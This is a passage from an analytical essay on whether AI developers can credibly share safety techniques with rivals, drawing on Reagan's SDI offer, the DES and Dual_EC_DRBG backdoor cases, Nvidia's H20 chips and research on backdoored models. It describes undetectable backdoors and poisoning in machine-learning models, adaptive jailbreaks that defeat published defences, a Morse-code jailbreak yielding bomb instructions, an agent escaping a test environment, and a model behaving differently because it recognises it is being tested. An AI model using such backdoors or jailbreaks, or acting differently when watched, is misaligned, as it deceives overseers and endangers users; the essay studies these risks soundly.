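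There is good evidence that Reagan meant the offer, because it also appears in records of internal discussions, where he had no Soviet audience to impress. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* contains Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's account of a closed White House meeting in June 1986. Reagan said the United States would invite the Soviets to watch tests, and would share the defense with them and the world once it was known to work. Written guidance from later that month, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, sets out the same plan: either side would share its system after tests that both had witnessed, and eventually all "responsible nations" would have it.

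Reagan also kept to the idea after the summit. In his public account of the talks, reproduced by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, he described a treaty, to be signed immediately, that would let the Soviets observe tests, with sharing to follow. At a later closed meeting, he proposed "an international SDI", according to *Cold War*, the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's archive entry for the minutes. A writer in War on the Rocks once doubted that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons but became convinced after 20 years of working with the records.

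The same records show other motives. In discussing the plan with Reagan, Secretary of State George Shultz said his key aim was to "lock in SDI" for later administrations, and Reagan agreed that such a treaty would do that. An internal White House message about Reagan's July 1986 letter to Gorbachev, published by the Office of the Historian, calls SDI "NOT a bargaining chip" and describes a new agreement that would accommodate the American program. Talking points written just after Reykjavik, quoted in a second Office of the Historian *Editorial Note*, call SDI the "necessary lever" for getting the Soviets to discuss deep cuts in missiles. Reagan could have wanted both to protect the program and to share its results, but officials who valued it as a lever had less reason to want it shared.

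Reagan administration officials did study how to share space-based defenses with the Soviet Union. In July 1986, John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, reported on a proposal for joint American and Soviet control in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*. He wrote that an interagency group had found that the Soviets might be able to disable the system covertly or learn enough to develop countermeasures. The group drew up criteria for judging other proposals, which required any sharing to be "consistent with U.S. technology transfer policy" and invulnerable to countermeasures.

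The first of these criteria tied the offer to the kind of restrictions Gorbachev complained about three months later. The second was hard to meet because a country that receives a defense can study it for weaknesses, just as a company could study a rival's classifier. Gorbachev may have been wrong about Reagan, but he had good reason to doubt that the American government would deliver. Even if he had read Weinberger's notes, he would have learned more about what Reagan wanted than about what the next president would do.

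### Promises by a country that is far ahead

Patell and Guest examine a similar problem, in which the country leading in AI promises not to misuse its power. They imagine that the United States, well before anyone else, develops AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work. Other countries might fear that it would use this lead to threaten their survival, and might even start a war to prevent that. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily give any country such power, but the fear alone could be dangerous. They propose a response they call restraint, in which the United States would show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if it could.

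Their formal model has two kinds of leading state, restrained and aggressive. The rival must decide whether to attack before the leader gains its advantage, without knowing which kind it faces. Sunk costs don't help the rival tell them apart, because an aggressive state will accept any loss that a restrained state would. It gains more from avoiding an early war, since it keeps the chance to dominate later. This result may not apply to an offer to share a classifier, because a sincere A may gain more from B's safety than an insincere A gains from delaying B.

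Tied hands can work in the model if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the value of domination. Both kinds of state then keep their word, as both kinds of company did under the $5 million contract. But domination could be worth far more than ordinary penalties may be able to offset. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefited, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the country. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. It resembles time inconsistency, because the reward for breaking the promise grows with the leading state's power.

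They also describe a type shift problem, in which the leader's aims change. A new government might be more aggressive, or the old one might become so as domination came within reach. In the model, a rival holds back only if the chance of such a change is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If it would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination, it would attack when the risk was above 10%, even if a signal had convinced it that the leader's present intentions were good.

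Patell and Guest therefore propose combining several measures. Diplomacy consists mostly of assurances that an insincere state could also give, but regular meetings can show whether the leader's aims are changing. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI systems to behave. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. Any such law would need careful wording. One past bill would have required consultation on combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might not meet either condition.

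The more speculative proposals are commitment devices. The United States could place assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. Money is a poor choice, because a sum that is large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. A country that got its deposit back on a fixed date could also attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips instead. The United States could house them in a jurisdiction it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a violation. The United States might take them back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

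It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or systems that automatically disable important American assets after a first strike. The nearest precedent Patell and Guest give for the second idea is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under that deal, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of a serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

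Patell and Guest admit that these proposals have drawbacks. A false alarm could disable the systems a country needs to defend itself, and an enemy could try to trick defensive weapons into staying locked. Limits on what AI systems may help with could block useful research, because many discoveries have both peaceful and military uses. Making the limits permanent could be worse, since developers might then be unable to correct a system with the wrong goals, and someone could use the same method to lock in malicious goals. New rules for AI weapons might also convince rivals that such weapons were coming and speed up the race. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept the strongest measures today, and they are not sure it should.

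Verification is another obstacle. Rivals would need to know that the AI systems they could see were really limited, and that the United States had no others hidden in secret data centers. Patell and Guest say the technology for checking a system's limits is still at an early stage. Checking for hidden systems might require invasive tracking of computing power across the country.

They are more hopeful about a rival that is unsure whether domination is possible, or whether the United States will achieve it or would want to. Such a rival might need only a little reassurance to decide against war. The promise also might not have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up. Similarly, if B can build a good classifier of its own within a year, it needs A's promise to hold only until then.

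## Fear that the shared technique is a trap

A penalty or a deposit can make A deliver the classifier on time, but B may still be afraid to install it. The package could contain a hidden weakness, lack something important, or send information about B's customers back to A.

### Flaws, omissions and backdoors

Suppose B installs the classifier and later discovers that it misses harmful requests written in one unusual style. If A didn't know about the gap, it is an honest flaw. If A knew and held back the training examples that would have closed it, it is a deliberate omission. If A hid the gap in the classifier so that only A could use it, it is a backdoor. B sees the same missed requests in every case, because the difference lies in what A knew and wanted.

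A's interest in B's safety gives B only limited protection against a backdoor. A would suffer from a pandemic too, so it wouldn't want B's model to have a weakness that terrorists might find and use to start one. But a weakness that only A can use doesn't expose A to that danger, and A could save it until it wanted B's model to do something disgraceful in public.

The best-documented examples come from cryptography. The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, and outsiders have suspected it of sabotaging two public standards. They appear to have been wrong to suspect a hidden weakness in one, but right about the other.

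### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 and 1974, the US National Bureau of Standards asked for ciphers to protect the government's unclassified data. After consulting the National Security Agency (NSA), it chose one from IBM and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Critics alleged that the NSA had tampered with the cipher to create a "trapdoor" for itself, and had forced IBM to shorten the key, the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt messages. Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated, and the committee's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reports their findings.

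Much of the suspicion concerned the S-boxes, eight tables that each turn six bits of data into four. IBM published the tables but not all the reasons for the numbers in them. Experts at a 1977 workshop judged the cipher sound but complained that they could not assess it fully without those reasons. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had turned up something sensitive, which the agency had asked it not to discuss.

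Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, published the explanation in 1994 in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The designers had kept secret an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a known way. The key affects both messages in a pair equally, so it cancels out of the difference between them, and the attacker can follow that difference through the cipher's 16 rounds. IBM's team knew about the attack by 1974, but outside researchers didn't publish it until around 1990.

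The designers chose S-boxes that make the difference hard to follow. An attacker can correctly predict how it will pass through any one S-box at most one time in four. Even a shortened attack covers 12 rounds and requires correct predictions for about 19 S-boxes, which would happen roughly once in 275 billion attempts. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who developed the attack in public, estimated that it would need about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, all encrypted on the victim's machine.

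Coppersmith was defending his own work. So was Dickie George, the NSA official who said in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that the agency had changed the S-boxes to strengthen them. Sources also differ on how much credit each man's employer deserves, since the Senate staff found that the NSA had assisted only indirectly with the S-boxes. But outsiders no longer have to trust either man, because Biham and Shamir published the attack and anyone can try it on DES. The S-boxes resist it much better than randomly chosen tables would, according to an encyclopedia article in SolarSPELL, a digital library.

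The critics had a stronger case about the key's length. According to an account quoted in the same article, the NSA wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. That left 256 times fewer keys to try than 64 bits would have. The Senate staff found that the NSA had convinced IBM the shorter key was sufficient. In a 2015 letter to Notices of the AMS, a mathematical society's journal, a group of mathematicians wrote that the agency had shortened the key to make DES breakable. Anyone with enough computing power could exploit the shorter key, so it was not a backdoor, whatever the motive.

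A bank deciding whether to use DES in 1977 could work out for itself how dangerous the short key was. At a workshop the year before, most participants had estimated that a machine costing $10 million to $12 million would need between six months and ten years to try every key. But the bank could not rule out a trapdoor in the S-boxes. A Senate staff study cleared the NSA in 1978, but the full version was classified, so the bank would have had to take the staff's word for it. It could take some comfort from the NSA's advice to the Federal Reserve Board to use DES for transferring funds. It also had few alternatives. George recalled only one other acceptable submission, and said that managing its keys would have been "horrendous".

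### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys, and an attacker who can predict those numbers can usually read the messages. Dual_EC_DRBG stretches a little true randomness into a long supply of random-looking numbers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the Bureau of Standards, put it into a standard in June 2006 along with three alternatives. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) say they know of no document published at the time that named the NSA as the method's source, though a NIST cryptographer later said that the agency had provided it.

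The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Mathematicians can add such points together, and so multiply them by whole numbers. The generator keeps a secret number, s. It uses s × Q to produce its output and s × P to produce its next secret number. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from s × Q to s. But some number d always links the two points, so that P = d × Q, and anyone who knows d can take an output and compute

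d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

This gives the attacker the generator's next secret number, which is enough to predict all its later outputs. The generator discards 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which is easy for a computer.

Someone who picked d first and calculated Q from it would know d, while someone who derived Q from, say, a public phrase almost certainly would not. In October 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the method at a workshop, where Q came from. Johnson answered that Q could have been generated in a way that made d hard for anyone to know, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. The exchange became public only in 2014.

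Outsiders had other reasons to doubt the generator. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and researchers in Norway and the Netherlands had shown before its adoption that its output was biased. In August 2007, Shumow and Ferguson of Microsoft explained in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* how an attacker could use d, and noted that the standard did not state how Q was derived. Later that year, in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called this "a weakness that can only be described as a backdoor". NIST wrote to him that it had "no evidence" that anyone had or would ever have the secret numbers, and kept the generator in the standard.

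In September 2013, newspapers reported that leaked NSA memos appeared to confirm the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. NIST (2013) strongly recommended that people stop using the generator. NIST (2014) removed it from the draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. NIST (2015) made the removal final.

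The number d has never become public, so the evidence for the backdoor is strong but indirect. To test the attack on real software, Bernstein, his colleagues and several other researchers had to replace the standard's points with their own. They could then break a connection from one version of RSA's product in under three seconds. The mathematicians who wrote to the Notices also complained that an NSA official defending the agency "never issues a direct denial".

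In late 2007, a software company could not have known whether the NSA held d, but it didn't need to know, because the same standard offered three faster generators. When a company loses nothing by refusing a shared technique, even a 1% chance of a trap is reason enough to refuse. The bank considering DES had a harder choice, because it might have had to use something worse instead.

The NSA's silence did little to distinguish the cases, because an honest agency protecting a secret method of attack and a dishonest one protecting d would both refuse to explain their numbers. The response to an obvious remedy, replacing Q, was more revealing. NIST could have generated a fresh Q and recommended that, but the standard advised users against generating their own points, and NIST's rules denied certification to products that did. A giver with nothing to hide has little reason to insist on an unexplained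 number when the receiver could replace it, so B should ask why if A won't let it change some arbitrary part of the classifier.

### Nvidia's H20 chips

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, an AI chip sold in China. These included whether someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", Fortune (2025) reported.

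The regulator's published statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, gives two grounds for concern. It says that US lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported advanced chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* links the lawmakers' call to a bipartisan bill from May 2025, one of several proposals for enforcing American chip export rules. Xinhua (2025), the Chinese state news agency, reported that the regulator also asked Nvidia for supporting documents.

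Neither point is evidence that the H20 contained such a function. If anything, lawmakers who want to require location checks probably believe that the chips lack them. But the bill showed that people in Washington wanted American chips to report where they were, which made it more plausible that a later chip would. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to keep its Chinese customers' trust, but it would have to obey an American law, so its denial could be true in July 2025 and out of date a year later. Beijing may also have had commercial reasons to cast doubt on an American chip, since Chinese companies make competing ones.

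If US law openly required a location check, the check would be surveillance but not a backdoor, because the buyer would know about it. A Chinese company that received safety software from an American rival could reasonably look for the same function in it, even if the rival was sincere. The rival can do little to ease this suspicion, because it comes from what the US government has proposed.

### Which forms can B inspect?

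Writing its own software from A's published idea would not fully protect B. Dual_EC_DRBG was also published, and programmers at several companies wrote their own versions of it, but they all copied the same Q. To rebuild A's classifier safely, B would have to replace or justify every choice A had not explained, such as an oddly worded exception in the rules.

People can read code and still miss even large problems. OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption library, included a version of Dual_EC_DRBG that passed official validation even though it failed its own self-test every time. It therefore probably never ran for anyone. The flaw was accidental, and it happened to protect OpenSSL's users from the backdoor.

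A trained model is much harder to check, because nobody can read its purpose from its weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a malicious developer can add a backdoor to any model, and that testers will not find it by giving the model inputs and watching its answers. The method uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless an input carries the right code, and a tester is no more likely to find such an input than to forge a signature.

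Access to the weights might reveal the extra components that such a backdoor needs. But Goldwasser and colleagues also show that, for certain learning methods, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

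The proof about full access applies to a family of fairly simple methods. It does not establish that a filter made by fine-tuning a large language model could hide a backdoor equally well. In practice, attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning, or adding doctored examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), as its title indicates, distinguishes these from backdoors protected by cryptography. If that is right, B has a better chance of finding a poisoned backdoor than a cryptographic one, but no guarantee.

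B might also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious defense in ML models* (Goldwasser and three co-authors, 2025) proposes ways to do this, but they are guaranteed to work only when the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern. The line between harmful and harmless biology questions is unlikely to follow such a pattern.

Training data may pass on hidden traits, even though it looks easier to inspect because B's staff can read it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that data can carry a model's traits without any reference to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a setup in which researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes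 starts giving answers like "Purrfect!", although there is no reference to cats in its training data. Researchers have found the effect in models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google.

This matters for the classifier because a language model writes many of its training examples. If A's model had a quirk, the examples could pass it on to B even if every example looked fine, and A might not know about the quirk either.

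Two findings make this less worrying. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when teacher and student started from the same underlying model, and rivals usually build their own models. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. If that is right, B could avoid the effect by training without LoRA. The explanation is less certain for OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

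If A keeps the classifier on its own computers, B cannot inspect it, and A can change the software at any time.

### What lowers the fear

Open publication lets people who trust neither side look for problems. When NIST needed a successor to the DES encryption standard, it held a public contest from 1997 to 2000. Designers from twelve countries submitted fifteen ciphers and had to explain their design choices. Other cryptographers found successful attacks on five, and a Belgian design won. American companies and government agencies adopted it widely, even though many cryptographers had come to doubt NIST's independence from the NSA.

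Publication doesn't help if users ignore the experts. Dozens of commercial software libraries still offered Dual_EC_DRBG six years after Shumow and Ferguson's warning. A giver can also publish its reasons and still cheat. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, analyze an attacker who knows a secret weakness in some elliptic curves and wants one of them to become a standard. If the public will accept many explanations for a curve, the attacker can keep trying explanations until one produces a weak curve.

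Rebuilding the classifier independently costs more but gives B more protection, provided that B chooses its own examples and random numbers for training. B could then run both classifiers and block any text that either one flags. A backdoor in A's classifier could let a harmful request through only if B's classifier missed it too. B would pay for more computing and refuse more harmless requests, and A could still have hidden a phrase that made its classifier block ordinary text.

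Joint development lets each side contribute to the choices that would otherwise look suspicious. If A and B each submitted a random number before seeing the other's, and trained the classifier with a combination of the two, neither could steer the result. This protects B only if its engineers understand the rest of the design. While drafting a related standard, Kelsey left a note beside a passage on Dual_EC_DRBG and similar methods, saying he had reached "the limit of [his] competence" and asking for help from, among others, "the NSA guys".

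The giver's own use of a technique is reassuring about weaknesses that anyone might exploit. George argued that DES "had to be as good as advertised" because the US government and American banks were going to use it. The giver's use is much less reassuring about a backdoor that only the giver can open. George said in 2014 that the NSA had planned to use Dual_EC_DRBG too, but an agency that alone knew d could have done so safely unless someone else got control of the backdoor. Customers of Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, were exposed in this way when an attacker replaced the Q in its products, a change the company discovered in 2015. An independent evaluator could check whether A runs the same classifier as B. If it does, A's own customers face a similar risk.

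A giver that expects distrust can also let somebody else build the technique. The NSA decided early on not to submit its own cipher for DES because, George said, "we felt there wouldn't be a lot of trust". People still suspected IBM's cipher because the NSA had advised on the design and would not let IBM explain the S-boxes.

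## Know-how that strengthens the rival

Apart from B's worry about what A may have hidden in the package, A worries about what B may gain from it. A method that makes B's models safer can also make them better at other work, and B's engineers can learn a lot about A from a tool that A built. These losses to A are part of c, the competitive cost in the sharing condition, so the larger they are, the less B can count on A to deliver.

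### Three ways for A to lose

A safety technique has a capability externality when it also makes a model more powerful in general. Suppose A shares with B a training method that makes models follow safety rules more closely. If it also makes them follow a programmer's instructions more closely, B gets a better programming assistant as well as a safer one.

A can also lose secrets. If A built its classifier from its own language model, B's engineers could study the weights for clues about how A builds models, even if the classifier added nothing to B's products. A could avoid much of this leak by rebuilding the classifier on a model that anyone can download. Rebuilding it would not help with the training method, because the capability gain comes from the method itself. Some techniques are simple enough to explain without revealing much about what they protect. In the 1960s, for example, the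 United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of early permissive action links, which are devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation.

The last danger is that an outsider who wants help making a pathogen could study a published filter to find requests that it misses. B gains nothing from this and may suffer as much as A. Sending the filter to B privately would reduce this danger, but B would still get any capability gain.

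A technique can also help B compete without making its models more capable. If hospitals won't buy B's chatbot because it invents drug doses, a fix wins B those customers. Bucknall and colleagues count this among the ways safety research can advance AI, since developers may reuse that research to make a system fit for release. But almost any safety technique that works makes a product more attractive to somebody, so A would have little left to offer if it refused to share anything with commercial value.

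### Four risks and four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues (April 2025) examine these dangers for states, using the United States and China as their main example. They describe four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. First, the research might advance the most capable AI in the world, which would be unwelcome to a state that wanted the gain for itself. Second, it might help the rival in particular to catch up, through either the results or the knowledge and equipment supplied for the project. Third, it might expose sensitive information. Researchers can't estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, without knowing that infrastructure well. Fourth, a partner might use the project to cause harm, by planting a backdoor in shared software or misusing shared resources.

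They then rate four areas of research against each risk:

| Area | Advances AI globally | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
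| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Sharing verification techniques carries little risk of strengthening a rival, because confirming a claim rarely improves the system and the two sides can limit the check to properties they both already know about. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let its members fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data center might still notice how its security works, or one side might build a hidden way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

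Protocols are agreed procedures, for example for when to test a model and what to do if it fails. They get the best ratings because they mostly contain what both sides already know, and the drafters can leave out anything secret. Rivalry can still affect them. States and companies have used international standards to favor their own industries, and politics could also lower the protocols' scientific quality.

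Infrastructure means the computers and software that researchers use. A computing cluster built for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model, although partners who share the cluster have a better chance of noticing. Testing software such as Inspect reveals much less about a country's existing systems. Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, can contain dangerous knowledge themselves, since a good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons contains expert knowledge about them.

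These ratings are the judgments of 22 researchers, all at European or North American institutions, and the table is labeled preliminary. Nobody measured how much a shared test or protocol had helped a rival. The researchers also chose areas where cooperation had already begun or had prominent supporters, which may explain why none scores worse than moderate. They did not rate alignment training or interpretability, the techniques that would change or expose B's models most directly.

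They set out to compare only risks, but the risks and benefits are connected. A protocol that records only what both sides already know can't reveal much, but neither side learns a new technique from it. In the bioweapons example, A could offer to help write a standard for what a good filter should catch. B would have little reason to doubt that offer but would still have to build the filter.

### Human feedback, tests, incidents and interpretability

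Training from human feedback is the standard example of a capability externality, and the only technique Bucknall and colleagues name when they introduce the idea. People compare several answers from a model and say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will like, then adjust the first model to give answers that the second predicts they will like. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems do what people want.

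Training language models on human feedback also made them much more useful. When OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022, human judges preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. A rival that received this method in 2021 would have gained a far better product, along with some safety, because the retrained models made up facts less often. Nobody could have shared one benefit without the other, since both came from training the model to give people the answers they wanted.

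Tests for dangerous abilities do not change a model, but they depend on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its best, and customers want that as much as testers do. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions raised one model's score on a standard test from 17.7% to 78.7%. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have since built that instruction into some of their reasoning models. A company that shared this technique to improve a rival's safety tests would also have improved the rival's products.

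A test can also guide someone who wants the dangerous ability. A developer trying to build a model that breaks into computers could use a reliable score to see which changes helped. A can avoid part of this problem by choosing test subjects that require no secrets about weapons, such as whether a model gives biased or false answers. A could also share the result without the method, telling B that models of a certain kind can now help with a certain step in making a pathogen, but not how A got them to do it. B would then have to trust A's result or find its own way to check it.

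Incident reports usually do little to make a rival's models more capable, but they can help attackers. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), an international agenda for safety research, gives the example of a model that was found, only after its release, to consistently explain how to build bombs when users asked in Morse code. A company that learned this could test its own models the same afternoon but would not learn how to build a better one. However, anyone who wanted bomb instructions could use the same report until developers fixed the problem. A would do best to warn other developers privately and publish later.

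Some incidents are harder to describe. If an AI agent escapes from a test environment, a full account may include the agent's methods, the layout of A's systems and the weakness it exploited. Bucknall and colleagues recommend that rivals agree on what counts as an incident and which details go to whom. Without an agreement, A's lawyers would probably make the report too vague to use. Public databases can't fully replace these reports, because they rely on news articles and miss incidents that companies keep to themselves.

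Interpretability is harder to judge. It studies how a model works, and engineers can use that knowledge to design another one. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that notice a repeated pattern and continue it. Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used a task based on induction heads to find weaknesses in a type of model that needs less computation, then designed a better one, called H3, that performed almost as well as the usual design. The Anthropic researchers were studying how models learn and could hardly have predicted that use.

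This does not prove that interpretability has done much to speed up AI. Its practical value for safety is uncertain too, although some companies now use it to supplement their tests for bad behavior. It is therefore unclear how much sharing interpretability tools would harm A or help B, so both will find it hard to tell whether the sharing condition holds.

### Defenses that attackers can study

A published cipher can stay secure because its users keep the key secret and can change it, but a classifier has no such key. Anyone who downloads the weights can try millions of phrasings on their own computers, where the company can't notice and close their account, then use the ones that get past the classifier on the real system.

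Even a written description of a defense can help a rival attack it. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and hidden instructions, adapting their methods to each one. They got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but those tests used attacks that were not designed for the defense being tested.

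However, attackers often succeed without inside knowledge. A public contest in 2025 produced over 60,000 successful attacks on the safety rules of 19 AI systems already in use. Publishing a filter does harm only to the extent that it makes attackers more successful. Publication matters a lot if a determined attacker would need two weeks to beat A's filter from outside but only two days with the weights. If the attacker could beat it in an hour either way, publication does little harm, though B also gains little from receiving the filter.

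Private sharing limits how many people can study the filter, but each new holder may leak it. If each company has a 2% chance of losing the filter's weights in a given year, sharing them with ten rivals raises the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to about 20%. The rivals would also have the same weak points, so a jailbreak that worked on one would probably work on all of them.

B can reduce this shared weakness by retraining the filter on its own examples or by building a different one from A's written rules. Building a different filter is less convenient for B, but it means attackers can reuse less of what works against A's. That benefit also gives A an honest reason to withhold the finished weights, though B may mistake the reason for an excuse.

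Bucknall and colleagues would keep working security measures confidential but develop verification tools in the open. The difference makes sense because the main fear about a verification tool is that a partner has rigged it, and outside scrutiny helps expose that. With a misuse filter, B also has to fear attackers who know how it works, so openness reduces the danger of rigging but increases the danger of attack.

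### Areas of mutual interest

More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed to the *Singapore Consensus* at a conference in April 2025, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua University in Beijing. They defined an "area of mutual interest" as research and information that a developer would share widely out of self-interest. They compared this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards. They expected to find such areas among verification methods, standards for managing risk and some evaluations.

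Their clearest example is a risk threshold, a test result beyond which a developer has to act. Knowing the threshold does not show a rival how to build a model that crosses it. They also suggested that a company or country might want to warn others about a new system that criminals could misuse worldwide, so that everyone could respond. But they noted that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities, rather than just testing for them, could be too sensitive to share.

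Researchers met again in Singapore in May 2026 and revised the agenda to describe an area of mutual interest as work that developers can collaborate on with minimal downside. This differs slightly from the 2025 definition, which would cover a technique that costs A $2 million and protects it from $4 million in losses, because A gains overall. Under the newer wording, the cost itself must be close to zero. That excludes some worthwhile exchanges, but it makes the remaining offers easier to believe, since A has little reason to go back on them.

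One of the new examples was a shared filter that removes material such as weapons instructions from a model's training text. The argument was that filters are easy to share and that no developer benefits from training on such material. The second point is mostly right, but a company that sells AI to vaccine researchers may want its model to know a lot about viruses, and a filter that removed too much would make that product worse. Other examples were ways to manage misuse of models that anyone can download, and tools built into chips that could confirm a claim without exposing trade secrets.

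The broad agreement in Singapore is encouraging, but it doesn't show that any company will share. The contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers. The agenda cites Bucknall and colleagues for its list of promising areas, and two of those colleagues, Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann, helped organize and write the agenda, so the two documents are not independent evidence that these areas are safe.

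In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, proposes a more flexible test. He argues that exchanges should strongly favor techniques that add safety over those that add capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he says, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

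Researchers have no agreed scale for such percentages, but the sharing condition shows what they would have to measure. Suppose an accident at B has a 10% chance of happening and would cost A $100 million. Making B 25% safer lowers the chance to 7.5%, which is worth $2.5 million to A. If the technique also makes B 2% more capable, and each 1% costs A $1 million in lost business, A loses $2 million and comes out $500,000 ahead. But if the initial chance of an accident were only 4%, the same technique would save A $1 million and still cost it $2 million. The ratio of safety to capability is therefore a useful first filter, but A also needs to know how large the danger is.

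Sheehan thinks that methods of testing for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering a new pathogen or evading human control, would be among the most valuable things to exchange. Bucknall and colleagues consider methods in this area harder to share safely. Sheehan accepts that testing for an ability is sometimes close to building it, and suggests discussing general approaches to testing if technical details prove too risky. That would move the conversation toward protocols, which are less risky to share but also less informative.

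He also warns Americans not to assume that they will always be the ones sharing techniques. Chinese researchers have been inventive with much less computing power, and the next advance in testing could come from them. If each side expects to receive techniques as well as share them, the losses from making the other's AI more capable may partly cancel out.

### The case against sharing

A skeptic might accept everything Sheehan hopes for and still oppose an exchange, on these grounds:

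1. Most AI safety techniques also make AI systems more capable.
2. Nobody can reliably separate the two effects before sharing.
3. Sharing safety techniques therefore strengthens the rival.

Some well-known evidence seems to support the first premise. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave dozens of language models a range of general tests and combined each model's results into a single capability score. They then compared these scores with the models' results on tests that researchers used to measure safety. More capable models did better on many of the safety tests, including a popular test of truthfulness. A company could therefore pass off general progress in capability as progress on safety.

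Other safety tests did not follow this pattern. More capable models were not reliably better at resisting jailbreaks, and they knew more about making weapons. The correlations show that a more capable model tends to score better on a truthfulness test, but the skeptic needs to show that a technique for improving truthfulness makes a model more capable. Human feedback had something like this effect, but a classifier outside the model does not make the model itself more capable.

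Later work has separated safety from capability more cleanly. In 2025, Ren and different colleagues published a test that first establishes what a model takes to be true, then pressures it to say something else. Larger models knew more but were no more honest. The same year, O'Brien and colleagues showed that removing text about biological hazards from a model's training data made it over ten times more resistant to later retraining on that knowledge than methods applied after training did. A technique that works by removing knowledge is unlikely to give a rival a stronger model.

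Measuring safety has also become harder. In 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested, and concluded that its results were not reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. If a model behaves better because it recognizes a test, its score may reflect its ability to spot tests, which is a capability. The 2024 correlations would arguably be even harder to interpret today.

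The second premise holds for only some techniques. A could apply a technique to a freely available model and run the same general tests before and after. If the scores don't rise, B probably won't gain much from using the technique as A intended. This check works well for a data filter or a finished classifier, but not for an idea like induction heads, because the capability gain came from a use that the original researchers hadn't thought of.

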